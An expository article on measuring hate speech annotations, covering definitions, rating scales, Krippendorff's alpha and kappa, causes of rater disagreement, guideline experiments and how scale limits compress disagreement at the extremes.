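# Measuring how hateful a post seems: rating scales, rater disagreement and their effect on hate speech detection

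## What raters are asked, and how agreement is measured

Hate speech, in everyday use, is speech that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Social media companies remove it, some countries prosecute it, and researchers count it and build software to detect it. All of them need posts that somebody has already judged. A research team therefore collects posts, shows them to raters (volunteers, paid crowd workers, experts or, lately, language models) and records each rater's answers.

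The answers often differ. They depend on the post, the rater and the instrument, which is everything used to collect the judgement: the definition, the wording of the question, the answer options, their order and the layout of the screen.

Researchers ask raters about hatefulness and offensiveness, which are easy to confuse. Hatefulness is how strongly a post attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, as a rater judges it or as researchers estimate it from ratings. Offensiveness is how much a post offends its reader, whether or not it attacks a group. For example, a crude joke about a reader's football team may be very offensive to that reader without being at all hateful.

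### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

A post demanding that a town keep out families of a certain religion is hate speech under almost any definition, even if it contains no rude words. A post that swears at a late train attacks nobody, but it counts as offensive language under the rules of OLID, a well-known collection of labelled tweets. OLID's definition, reprinted in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), covers profanity as well as insults and threats. Toxicity concerns the effect on a conversation. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) quotes a definition of toxic language as language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it will probably make someone leave the discussion. A comment telling someone that only a fool would ask such a question, and to ask it elsewhere, is toxic even though it doesn't swear or mention any group.

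That definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they used the service: 83 used it as a baseline for testing detectors, and the other 140 used it as a measuring tool. A good part of what the literature calls toxicity is therefore the output of this one service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to run it.

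Hate speech differs from other hostile language because it refers to the target's group. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) give the example "They should lock you up!" The sentence is threatening, but they do not count it as hate speech, even if the target belongs to a persecuted minority, because nothing in it refers to that membership. They would count it if it included a slur for the group.

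Khurana and colleagues list five questions that a definition of hate speech has to answer: which groups count as targets, whether a socially dominant group can be one, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative reference is enough, and what consequences the speech might have. People have good reasons to answer these differently. Belgian criminal law, unlike Dutch law, treats language as a basis for a protected group. A platform that wants its users to feel safe will define hate speech more broadly than a prosecutor who can act only on punishable speech.

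The United Nations acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The working definition in its *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their identity. This is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international law forbids.

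Raters see little of this debate. In computational research, a definition usually takes the form of guidelines for raters, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes, and the aim is to get labels consistent enough to train and test software. Two datasets can both be labelled "hate speech" even though their raters answered different questions.

### The instruments

The simplest question to ask raters is whether a post is hate speech, yes or no. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked internet users this in a survey on German tweets about the refugee crisis. The question is quick to answer and resembles a moderator's choice, but raters would answer "yes" both for a post that barely qualifies and for a call for murder.

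Some studies give raters three labels instead of two. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers sort tweets into hate speech, offensive language only, and neither. They separated the first two because software that searches for particular words tends to treat every tweet containing them as hate speech. The crowd workers for *Latent Hatred* (2021) chose between explicit hate, implicit hate (expressed without open abuse, for example through stereotype or sarcasm) and no hate.

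With a rating scale, the rater picks from an ordered set of options. Ross and colleagues asked how offensive each tweet was, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 6 (very offensive). *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) used two five-point scales, one for offensiveness and one for hatefulness, and assigned normal tweets a 0 without any rating.

In best-worst scaling, raters compare posts instead of judging them one at a time. Each rater sees a small set, often four posts, and picks the most hateful and the least hateful. With four posts, these two picks show which post is more hateful in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Researchers combine many such picks to calculate a score for each post.

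In magnitude estimation, raters can give a post any number, in proportion to how hateful it seems. If a rater gives one post a 10, a post that seems three times as hateful gets a 30. The scale has no upper limit, but one rater's 30 means little compared with another's until researchers convert their numbers to a common scale.

Researchers can ask raters several narrow questions, such as whether a post dehumanises its target or supports violence, instead of asking for one overall verdict. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used a statistical method called the Rasch model to combine the answers into a position on a spectrum from calls for genocide to supportive speech. Answering several questions about each post takes time. The project's crowd workers took a median of 49 minutes to rate 26 comments, or nearly two minutes each.

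### What the numbers allow

The kind of answer raters give limits the arithmetic that can be done with it. Nominal answers, such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech", are names, so we can say only that they differ. Ordinal answers have an order, so a 4 is more than a 3, but the size of the difference is unknown. Interval answers also have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so the gap between 1 and 2 is as large as the gap between 4 and 5.

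Three-way labels form an ordinal scale, from "neither" through "offensive" to "hate speech", only if every hateful post ranks above every merely offensive one. It is not clear what quality that ranking would be based on. Many readers will find a hateful but polite demand to keep certain families out of town less offensive than a string of obscenities.

Anyone who averages ratings of 1 to 5 treats them as interval data, in which the steps between adjacent options are equal. Suppose two raters both give post A a 3, while post B gets a 1 and a 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so A ranks as more hateful. Now suppose the step from 3 to 4 is really three times as large as the steps below it, so a 4 should count as 6. With the same answers, post B then averages 3.5 and ranks as more hateful than A. Anyone who averages the ratings also assumes that one rater's 4 is as severe a judgement as another's.

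Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, state that they assume the rating options are equally spaced when they compute the spread of ratings. In one of their collections, they number the options "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2. This places "maybe" exactly halfway, which may well not be what raters mean. The assumption probably does little harm when comparing posts whose average ratings are far apart, but small differences between averages are less reliable.

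### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts on which two raters give the same answer. Raters who answered without reading the posts would still agree on some of them, and on most of them if nearly all their answers were "no". Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that raw agreement also gets harder to reach as the number of options grows. A percentage from a binary question is therefore not comparable with one from a six-point scale.

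Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what would arise if the answers had nothing to do with the posts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Raters who disagree more than chance would produce get a negative value.

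For example, suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question about ten posts. They agree on "yes" for one post and "no" for seven, and they split on the other two. Raw agreement is 80%, and observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, will differ. Four of the 20 answers are "yes" (two from the post they agreed on and one from each split) and 16 are "no", so that chance is 2 × 4 × 16 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.337. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.337, or about 0.41.

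The result depends heavily on prevalence, the share of posts that carry the label "hateful". Keep the two splits and change only how often the raters agree on "yes":

| Both "yes" | Both "no" | Split | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.526 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.337 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.189 | −0.06 |

In the last row, the raters never agree on a single hateful post, and alpha drops below zero despite 80% agreement. This is a practical concern because hate speech is rare. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, cite an estimate that it makes up less than 3% of Twitter posts. Alpha can therefore differ between a random sample of posts and a collection that researchers have stocked with likely hate speech, even if the raters are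 equally careful.

With rating scales, alpha can weight each disagreement by its size, and the weights depend on the level of measurement. Nominal alpha counts every mismatch as 1. Interval alpha uses the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Ordinal alpha uses ranks, and the weight grows with the number of answers that fall between the two ratings. Krippendorff computes all three versions on one small set of answers from four raters and gets 0.743 (nominal), 0.815 (ordinal) and 0.849 (interval). The gap is much larger in an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, where five raters judged 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale and nominal alpha was 0.48 but ordinal alpha was 0.76. An alpha for a rating scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they computed.

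Many papers report a kappa instead. Cohen's kappa handles only two raters and nominal answers, and it computes chance agreement from each rater's own rate of "yes". In the example of the ten posts, Cohen's kappa is 0.375 if each rater said "yes" to one of the two disputed posts. It rises to 0.412 if the same rater said "yes" to both, although one rater is now more ready to say "yes" than the other. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because systematic disagreement can inflate it. Alpha is 0.406 in both cases, since the pool of answers is the same.

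Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters and pools their answers much as alpha does. But it can be used only with nominal answers and does not correct for small samples, so it is 0.375 for the ten posts. Its difference from alpha shrinks toward zero as the number of posts grows. Alpha can also be calculated when answers are missing, which is an advantage in crowd work, where hardly anyone judges every post.

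Ross and colleagues report that Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. The alphas in their own survey were far lower, between 0.18 and 0.29. Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, where any trained rater should be able to replace any other. A low alpha means that the raters are not interchangeable in this way, but it does not show why.

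### Why two raters differ

Raters may disagree because one of them misread the post, forgot the guidelines or stopped paying attention. The post may also be ambiguous, so that two attentive people take it to mean different things. Or they may understand it the same way but hold it to different standards.

Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give examples that distinguish ambiguity from differences in raters' standards. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but raters disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. A threat to "take out" somebody is ambiguous if the next noun could be an insult for a woman or the ordinary word for a female dog. "Wow, they are such a great community" raises both problems, because a rater has to decide whether the writer is being sarcastic and, if so, how severe the sarcasm is.

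In principle, these causes of disagreement can be told apart. Careless raters tend to contradict themselves when they rate the same post again. If a post is ambiguous, more context should resolve the disagreement. If raters have different standards, they should still disagree after rating the post again or seeing more context, and one rater should be stricter than another across many posts. Rahman and colleagues looked for self-contradiction by breaking the judgement into smaller tasks and checking whether each rater's answers were consistent. This can reveal carelessness without requiring different raters to agree.

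Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that raters answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency must come from inattention, but a conscientious rater may also read an ambiguous post differently on different days.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) counted the causes of disagreement between raters. They took 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had not all agreed about offensiveness, and a trained linguist assigned each tweet a main reason for the disagreement. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous wording, 360 to missing information and only 12 to carelessness.

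The tweets came from a collection whose makers had already screened out poor raters, so these figures are not evidence that carelessness hardly matters. The linguist inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text, without questioning the crowd workers, and treated a divisive topic as enough to suggest personal bias. About 40% of the tweets received more than one reason, most often subjectivity together with missing information. When a second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.591, so they disagreed on some of the reasons. Still, many disagreements between raters remained after screening that inattention does not easily explain.

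Xu and Jurgens count the task as a source of disagreement, alongside the post and the rater. The task affects disagreement largely through the other causes. If the definition is vague, each rater has to supply their own standard, and a long, tiring task makes raters careless. A new instrument can therefore raise or lower disagreement even if the posts and the raters' beliefs stay the same.

### Majority labels and soft labels

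Most detectors learn from one label per post, usually the majority label, which is the answer that most raters gave. For *Latent Hatred*, three crowd workers judged each tweet. At least two of them agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. On about half of the tweets, therefore, two raters outvoted the third, and the majority label doesn't show that disagreement. The outvoted rater may have been careless, but Xu and Jurgens warn that they may also have been the expert, or someone with a minority's view.

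A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If three of five raters call a post hate speech and two do not, the majority label is "hate speech" and the soft label is 0.6 "yes" and 0.4 "no". Soft labels also work for scales. Zhang and Çöltekin turn the ratings 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, into the shares 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. On a scale from 1 to 5, a post that everybody rates 3 and a post that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5 both average 3, but they have very different soft labels.

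Soft labels do not record why raters disagreed, so a three-to-two split looks the same whether the post was ambiguous or the raters had different standards. They are also imprecise when there are few raters. If the public were evenly divided over a post, three raters picked at random would all agree a quarter of the time, so unanimity among three raters is weak evidence that a post is clear-cut.

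## Experiments with definitions and guidelines

If raters disagree because each uses their own standard, giving them a shared one should improve agreement. In the experiments below, a definition of a sentence or two improved agreement only slightly. A detailed rulebook improved it greatly, but that raises the question of what the raters were agreeing about.

### A definition above every tweet

Ross and colleagues first tested their own agreement. They gathered 13,766 German tweets from early 2016 and kept 541 that a reader could understand without a picture, a link or an earlier tweet. Two of six researchers judged each tweet. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.38. One unclear case they cite is a claim that refugees will live off "our money". The claim generalises and may be unfair, but the definitions don't make clear whether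 it is hate speech.

For the main survey, 56 internet users judged 20 tweets in random order. They were randomly split into two groups. One group of 25 saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct as a definition, at the start and again above every tweet. The rule forbade users to promote violence against people, or to attack or threaten them, on grounds such as race, religion or disability. The other 31 people saw no definition and gave their own opinion. Both groups said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

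| | With definition | Without definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, hate speech" | 32.6% | 40.3% | .26 |
| "Yes, ban it" | 32.6% | 17.6% | .01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | .55 |

The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the definition had no effect. Only the gap on banning is too large to be easily explained by chance.

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across all three questions and both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The six-point scale did not produce reliable ratings either. This is a little surprising, because a scale lets raters place a borderline tweet between the extremes instead of choosing "yes" or "no". But the scale asked about offensiveness and the binary question about hate speech, so the comparison changes both the topic and the format.

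The definition did, however, nearly double support for a ban. People who saw the definition gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Among people who did not see it, 40.3% of answers were "hate speech" and only 17.6% were "ban", so in at least 22.7% of cases people called a tweet hate speech but opposed a ban. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition.

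A simpler explanation is that the definition may have changed how people understood the ban question without changing their views on free speech. The definition was Twitter's own list of things users may not do, and someone who has just decided that a tweet breaks Twitter's rules has little reason to say that Twitter should leave it up.

### Unreliable answers and stable averages

Individual raters agreed poorly, as the low alphas show, but the two groups judged the 20 tweets similarly overall. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the two sets of shares correlated at 0.895, where 1 would be a perfect match.

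For example, suppose that 60% of the public would call tweet A hate speech and 20% would say the same of tweet B. Two people picked at random will disagree about A 48% of the time and about B 32% of the time. But in random groups of 30, the share of "yes" answers will typically be within about 9 percentage points of 60% for A and within about 7 points of 20% for B. Differences between individual raters largely cancel out, so nearly every group will rank A above B.

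Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should report how reliable the averages are, as well as the single ratings. If R₁ is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

They checked this on a task unrelated to hate speech, in which people rated how similar two words are. They collected two new sets of ratings for 353 word pairs, with 13 ratings per pair in each set. Reliability was 0.574 for a single rating and 0.940 for the average of 13 ratings. The formula closely predicted this increase from just two ratings per pair.

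With an alpha of 0.18 and 25 raters, the average rating has a reliability of about 0.85. With an alpha of 0.29 and 31 raters, it is about 0.93. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for the intraclass correlation, which is closely related to alpha. If both groups in the German survey were measuring the same thing, averages this reliable should correlate at somewhere around 0.86 to 0.92. The actual correlation was 0.895, so the definition probably did little to change which tweets people found worse. But with only 20 tweets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.96.

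Most hate speech collections have far fewer than 25 raters per post. If alpha is 0.25, an average of three ratings has a reliability of only 0.5, and it takes 12 raters to reach 0.8. The formula also applies only to averages. Most collections keep majority votes instead, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for those.

The average rating can be stable across large random samples even when the public is divided, because each sample will contain people with opposing views in similar proportions. Averaging over more raters will not remove a prejudice that they all share.

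### Breaking the question into steps

Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, attributed disagreement between raters to the term "hate speech" itself, because people have different thresholds for applying it. They therefore designed a set of questions for Maltese newspaper comments that never uses the term. Raters first say whether the comment expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. If it is negative, they say whether it targets a group or an individual and, for an individual, whether the person is targeted for belonging to a group. They then choose how the comment expresses the attitude from a list of options such as insult, stereotyping, suggestion or threat. If it makes a suggestion, they say whether it calls for violence.

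The researchers worked out the yes/no label afterwards. They expected hate speech to combine a negative attitude towards a minority group or its members with a suggestion or a threat.

In a pilot, 24 people, mostly academics and students, judged 15 comments. Half read the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code and answered a binary question, and the other half went through the steps. Raw agreement was 76.8% with the binary question and 84.6% with the steps, and the researchers report Fleiss' kappa values of 0.54 and 0.69, respectively.

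They also report Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters would agree on half of all binary answers by chance, as 0.48 and 0.58. The figures can't all be right, because Fleiss' kappa always puts chance agreement on a binary question at 50% or more and so can't exceed Randolph's. A raw agreement of 76.8% gives a Randolph's kappa of (0.768 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.54, and 84.6% gives 0.69. It looks as if the two rows of results were swapped, in which case Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a smaller improvement than reported.

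Fifteen comments is also a very small sample, and the researchers chose them to include clear incitement, friendly comments and deliberately ambiguous ones. More importantly, the researchers, not the people who went through the steps, decided where hate speech begins. Applying the same line to everyone's answers would raise agreement even if the smaller questions were no easier to answer.

Some of the disagreement moved to the question of how a comment expressed its attitude, on which raters agreed much less than they did about the attitude itself and its target. Some raters said afterwards that they had been tempted to mark a comment as negative because it opposed their own views. Other comments were ambiguous. One commenter asked the authorities to let a Nigerian woman in Malta join her daughter in Nigeria. This may have been clumsy sympathy for a mother who wanted her child with her, or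 a call to deport her, and no series of steps will settle which the commenter meant.

Rahman and colleagues used steps on a much larger scale. Three crowd workers checked each of 4,999 tweets for derogatory or violent language and for a target group, then gave an overall verdict. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16, partly because only about 14% of the tweets were hateful. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to prevalence, was 0.58. But raw agreement was also lower than in Malta, at 72%. The steps don't guarantee high agreement, though they may have helped; no workers answered the binary question alone for comparison.

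A label derived from steps may not match what people would say if asked directly. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, workers' verdicts fitted the steps 94.5% of the time, but they gave their verdicts right after the steps, when they had good reason to be consistent.

Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label things differently depending on whether the question is about a fact or a rule. Their experiments used four invented codes, including one for comments in an online forum, each with three factual features. Some people judged whether the features were present, and others judged directly whether the item broke the rule. According to *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?*, a summary by the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel, models trained on the factual answers found more violations.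 A stepwise scheme may therefore label posts as hate speech that the same raters would have let pass.

### Own view or rulebook

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide from the start what they want from raters. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own view, and their disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a rulebook, and disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that it has a gap. Someone studying public opinion needs the first. An engineer building a filter for a platform needs the second, because the platform has a policy to enforce. (Facebook's moderators were working with 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, according to a leak.)

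Many collections fall in between. Röttger and colleagues put the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues in neither category, because the raters had a definition that relied on subjective criteria such as the writer's intent.

For an experiment, they selected 200 of those tweets, all of which had split the original three raters two to one. Sixty crowd workers in the UK, randomly assigned to three groups of ten men and ten women, judged all 200.

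| What the raters were asked | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed rulebook | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The one-sentence definition described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. It improved agreement no more than Twitter's rule had in the German survey. The posts that divided raters who read the definition did not differ systematically from those that divided the "own view" group, which suggests that these raters relied on their personal standards instead.

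The rulebook, in contrast, removed most of the disagreement among ordinary crowd workers, on tweets that the researchers had picked because people disagreed about them. This is good evidence that disagreement over hate speech is not a fixed property of the posts. However, the kappa of 0.78 comes from one rulebook and one set of tweets, so other projects may not do as well.

Khurana and colleagues treat their five questions as settings that a research team can adjust to its purpose when writing a rulebook. For example, a team can exclude socially dominant groups as targets, treat them like any other group, or include them only under stricter conditions, such as when a post calls for violence.

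A team can also decide separately for each part of the definition whether raters should use their own view or follow a rule. If it wants to know which groups people regard as possible targets, it can leave that part to the raters and fix the other four. It then knows what the raters disagree about, which it would not know if it simply asked "Is this hate speech?"

Most existing definitions leave a lot open without making this explicit. Khurana and colleagues compared the definitions used for 20 English collections. Eighteen specified target groups, but 14 did not specify what kind of reference to the group was required, and none took the speaker into account. The researchers did not test whether definitions built from their criteria raise agreement. They expect some disagreement to remain over borderline cases, as it does among judges in court.

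### Training and discussion

Guidelines usually improve when raters discuss their disagreements. For *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), a study of tweets about the 2020 US election, two raters did this and revised the guidelines. For instance, they decided that name-calling counts as hateful or offensive, and added abusive abbreviations they had missed. Between two rounds of this, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.42 to 0.73. A third rater then used the finished guidelines, and their agreement with one of the original raters was 0.62. The drop may mean little because the tweets were different, but the first two raters had probably also reached understandings they hadn't written into the guidelines.

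*HateDay* (2024) recruited 36 raters, three for each language or country, and had them repeat practice rounds of 100 posts until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7, before they moved on to 20,000 tweets per language or country. That agreement was measured only on the practice posts, and it may have been lower on the tweets that followed. In *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a competition on detecting hate speech in Indo-European languages, raters met online at least twice per language to discuss borderline cases, but often still could not agree.

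*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) recruited 18 volunteers from or close to organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. The volunteers attended a workshop and used the United Nations definition of hate speech. Three volunteers judged each tweet, 1,600 in all, as "yes", "unsure" or "no". Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. At least one rater said "yes" and another "no" on 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French.

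In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters in several languages sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neutral, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Agreement on whether a tweet was a scam averaged only 0.25, so hate speech is not uniquely hard to label.

Liartis and colleagues report far higher alphas than the German survey, but the workshop is not the only reason. The raters already worked on the subject, and the researchers had chosen the tweets so that roughly half would be hateful, which also favours a high alpha. Even so, only the French alpha is above Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.66.

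### Is there a right answer?

The approaches so far try either to reduce disagreement between raters or to record it. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to recording it as a set of equally valid opinions. They argue that although individuals hold stereotypes, groups create and share them, and researchers can catalogue the stereotypes of a given culture. Whether a post expresses a stereotype therefore has an answer, which depends on the society and the time, not on the reader. Offence, by contrast, is a feeling of outrage or disgust, and only the person who feels it knows how strong it is. For example, an American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning US flag.

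A post can therefore be hateful without offending its reader. Someone who says that women need protection may mean it kindly, and many readers will not mind, but on this view the statement still rests on a sexist stereotype. A rater who answers "not hateful" because the post did not bother them has rated their own reaction instead of the post's content.

Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in what raters can recognise. They cite a study in which white raters were much worse than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism, and they doubt that guidelines can make up for a lifetime of experience. They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting raters with relevant experience, and letting other raters say they lack it. They also recommend that a majority without this experience should not automatically overrule a few raters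 who have it. They concede that the boundaries of social norms are unclear and that finding the right raters for every post is probably impossible.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that whether a post is hateful or merely offensive depends on the reader, the reader's community and their threshold for harm, and is not an objective fact. If that is right, researchers should measure raters' own standards. Both sides distrust majority votes. Cercas Curry and colleagues do so because the outvoted rater may be correct, while the opposing view is that the outvoted rater's standard counts whether or not anyone could call it correct.

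The German survey is a weak test of the idea that hatefulness is a matter of shared culture and offensiveness a matter of personal feeling. If that were so, people should agree more about hatefulness. They did not to any useful degree, as alpha was below 0.3 for both. Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that untrained internet users confuse the two, or lack the experience to recognise hate speech. They may well be right, but the same could be said whenever raters disagree. To test the claim, researchers would need to identify competent raters by something other than their answers.

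Restricting the task to members of the targeted group may not settle whose judgement to trust, because they may disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which deals with slurs that communities have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that agreement will be low even within a community.

The view that each verdict is only a matter of personal taste has problems too. It would be hard to explain why, in the German survey, the tweets with high and low shares of "yes" were almost the same in two groups of strangers. Measuring personal standards properly is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per post, and their example, a study with 641 raters, covered just 15 posts.

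On the evidence here, people seem to agree a good deal about which posts are worse, but to disagree about how bad a post must be to count as hateful. Each position describes only part of this pattern.

### Agreement is not correctness

A rulebook that produces high agreement does not settle the dispute, because its criteria may still be poor. A rulebook that defined hate speech as any post with an exclamation mark would produce almost perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.78 in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows that 20 people applied the same criteria in much the same way, but it does not measure whether the criteria were good. If a rulebook leaves out stereotypes that sound like compliments, raters who follow it will all miss them.

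The French tweets of Liartis and colleagues are a real example of raters agreeing closely with one another but often contradicting earlier raters. These tweets had the highest alpha of the three languages, but the new majority labels matched those from the original collections on only 57% of them, compared with 66% for English and 72% for Greek. If about half the tweets are hateful, tossing a coin would match around 50%. The researchers suspect differences in definition, and perhaps errors in the older labels.

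Raters can agree on a label without following the same rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of raters judge 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. One pair chose the label, while the other chose which of 12 guidelines applied, without seeing the labels, and the researchers derived the label from that choice. In two batches, alpha for the derived labels was 0.46 and 0.58, not far below the first pair's 0.54 and 0.62. Alpha for the choice of guideline was only 0.29 and 0.39. When the raters picked different guidelines, their choices still led to the same label in most cases.

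The pair who chose labels directly said that they looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied increasingly on their own criteria. Four people judging news sentences are a small basis for conclusions about hate speech, but nothing in the result seems specific to news. Recording the guideline behind each label took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for labels alone. With that record, a platform that later drops one of its rules can see which labels depended on it and does not have to ask its raters to start again.

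## Where on the scale raters disagree

If people largely agree on which posts are worse but draw the line in different places, they should disagree most about posts near that line and little about the clearest cases. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments, five per comment. Raters agreed most on the least hateful comments, less on the most hateful ones, and least on moderately hateful ones. Different kinds of raters also seem to agree on extreme cases. In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, women and men judged them consistently.

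However, some of this pattern appears even when people rate something uncontroversial. In *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words*, people rated how concrete each word's meaning is, on a scale that went up to 10. They disagreed most about words in the middle of the scale and hardly at all about many of the words that averaged 10. Political feelings are unlikely to explain this, so the scale itself may produce part of the pattern.

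### The ceiling on disagreement

A common measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. On a scale from 1 to K, ratings with mean m cannot have a variance above

(m − 1) × (K − m)

To see why, take any rating r. It is between 1 and K, so (r − 1)(K − r) is never negative. Expanding the product shows that r² is at most (K + 1)r − K. The average of r² over all raters is therefore at most (K + 1)m − K. The variance is this average minus m², so it is at most (K + 1)m − K − m², which equals (m − 1)(K − m). The variance reaches this upper bound only if every rater picks either 1 or K.

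On a five-point scale, the ceiling is as follows:

| Average rating | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible variance | 0 | 1.75 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |

*Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) describes the plot of rater disagreement against average rating as an umbrella, high in the middle and low at both ends. Because ratings are whole numbers, raters must also disagree somewhat to produce an average such as 1.5.

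With few raters, even fewer combinations of ratings are possible. If five people rate a comment from 1 to 5 and the average is 1.2, four of them must have chosen 1 and the other 2. An average of 3 can come from twelve combinations, ranging from all five people choosing 3 to two choosing 1, one choosing 3 and two choosing 5.

Real ratings often stay well below the ceiling, but the ends of the scale can still compress them. Suppose opinions of two posts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step on the scale, centred on 3 for post A and on 1 for post B. Each rater picks the nearest option from 1 to 5, so everyone whose opinion of B lies below 1 has to answer 1. The ratings of A then have a variance of 1.02 and those of B only 0.40. Raters seem to agree much more about B, although their opinions of it differ just as much.

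### Separating agreement from the limits of the scale

One remedy is to compare the variance with the largest variance possible at the same average. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes an index called a_wg that does this:

a_wg = 1 − 2 × (observed variance ÷ largest possible variance)

The index is 1 if all raters agree, 0 if the variance is half its maximum, and −1 if it is at its maximum. (Both variances include the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies them by k ÷ (k − 1) for k raters.)

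This correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose one post gets the ratings 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and another gets 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The variances are 0.7 and 1.0, so raters seem to agree more about the milder post. But a_wg is 0.56 for the milder post and 0.60 for the other, because the milder post's lower average rating left less room for disagreement. For the imaginary posts A and B, a_wg is 0.49 and 0.43, which are close to equal, as they should be when opinions are equally spread.

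Unfortunately, a_wg would be most useful at very extreme averages, where O'Neill notes that it cannot be interpreted. The limits depend on the number of raters. With five raters and a five-point scale, the average has to lie between 1.8 and 4.2, which excludes the comments at either end. With 20 raters, the range widens to between 1.2 and 4.8.

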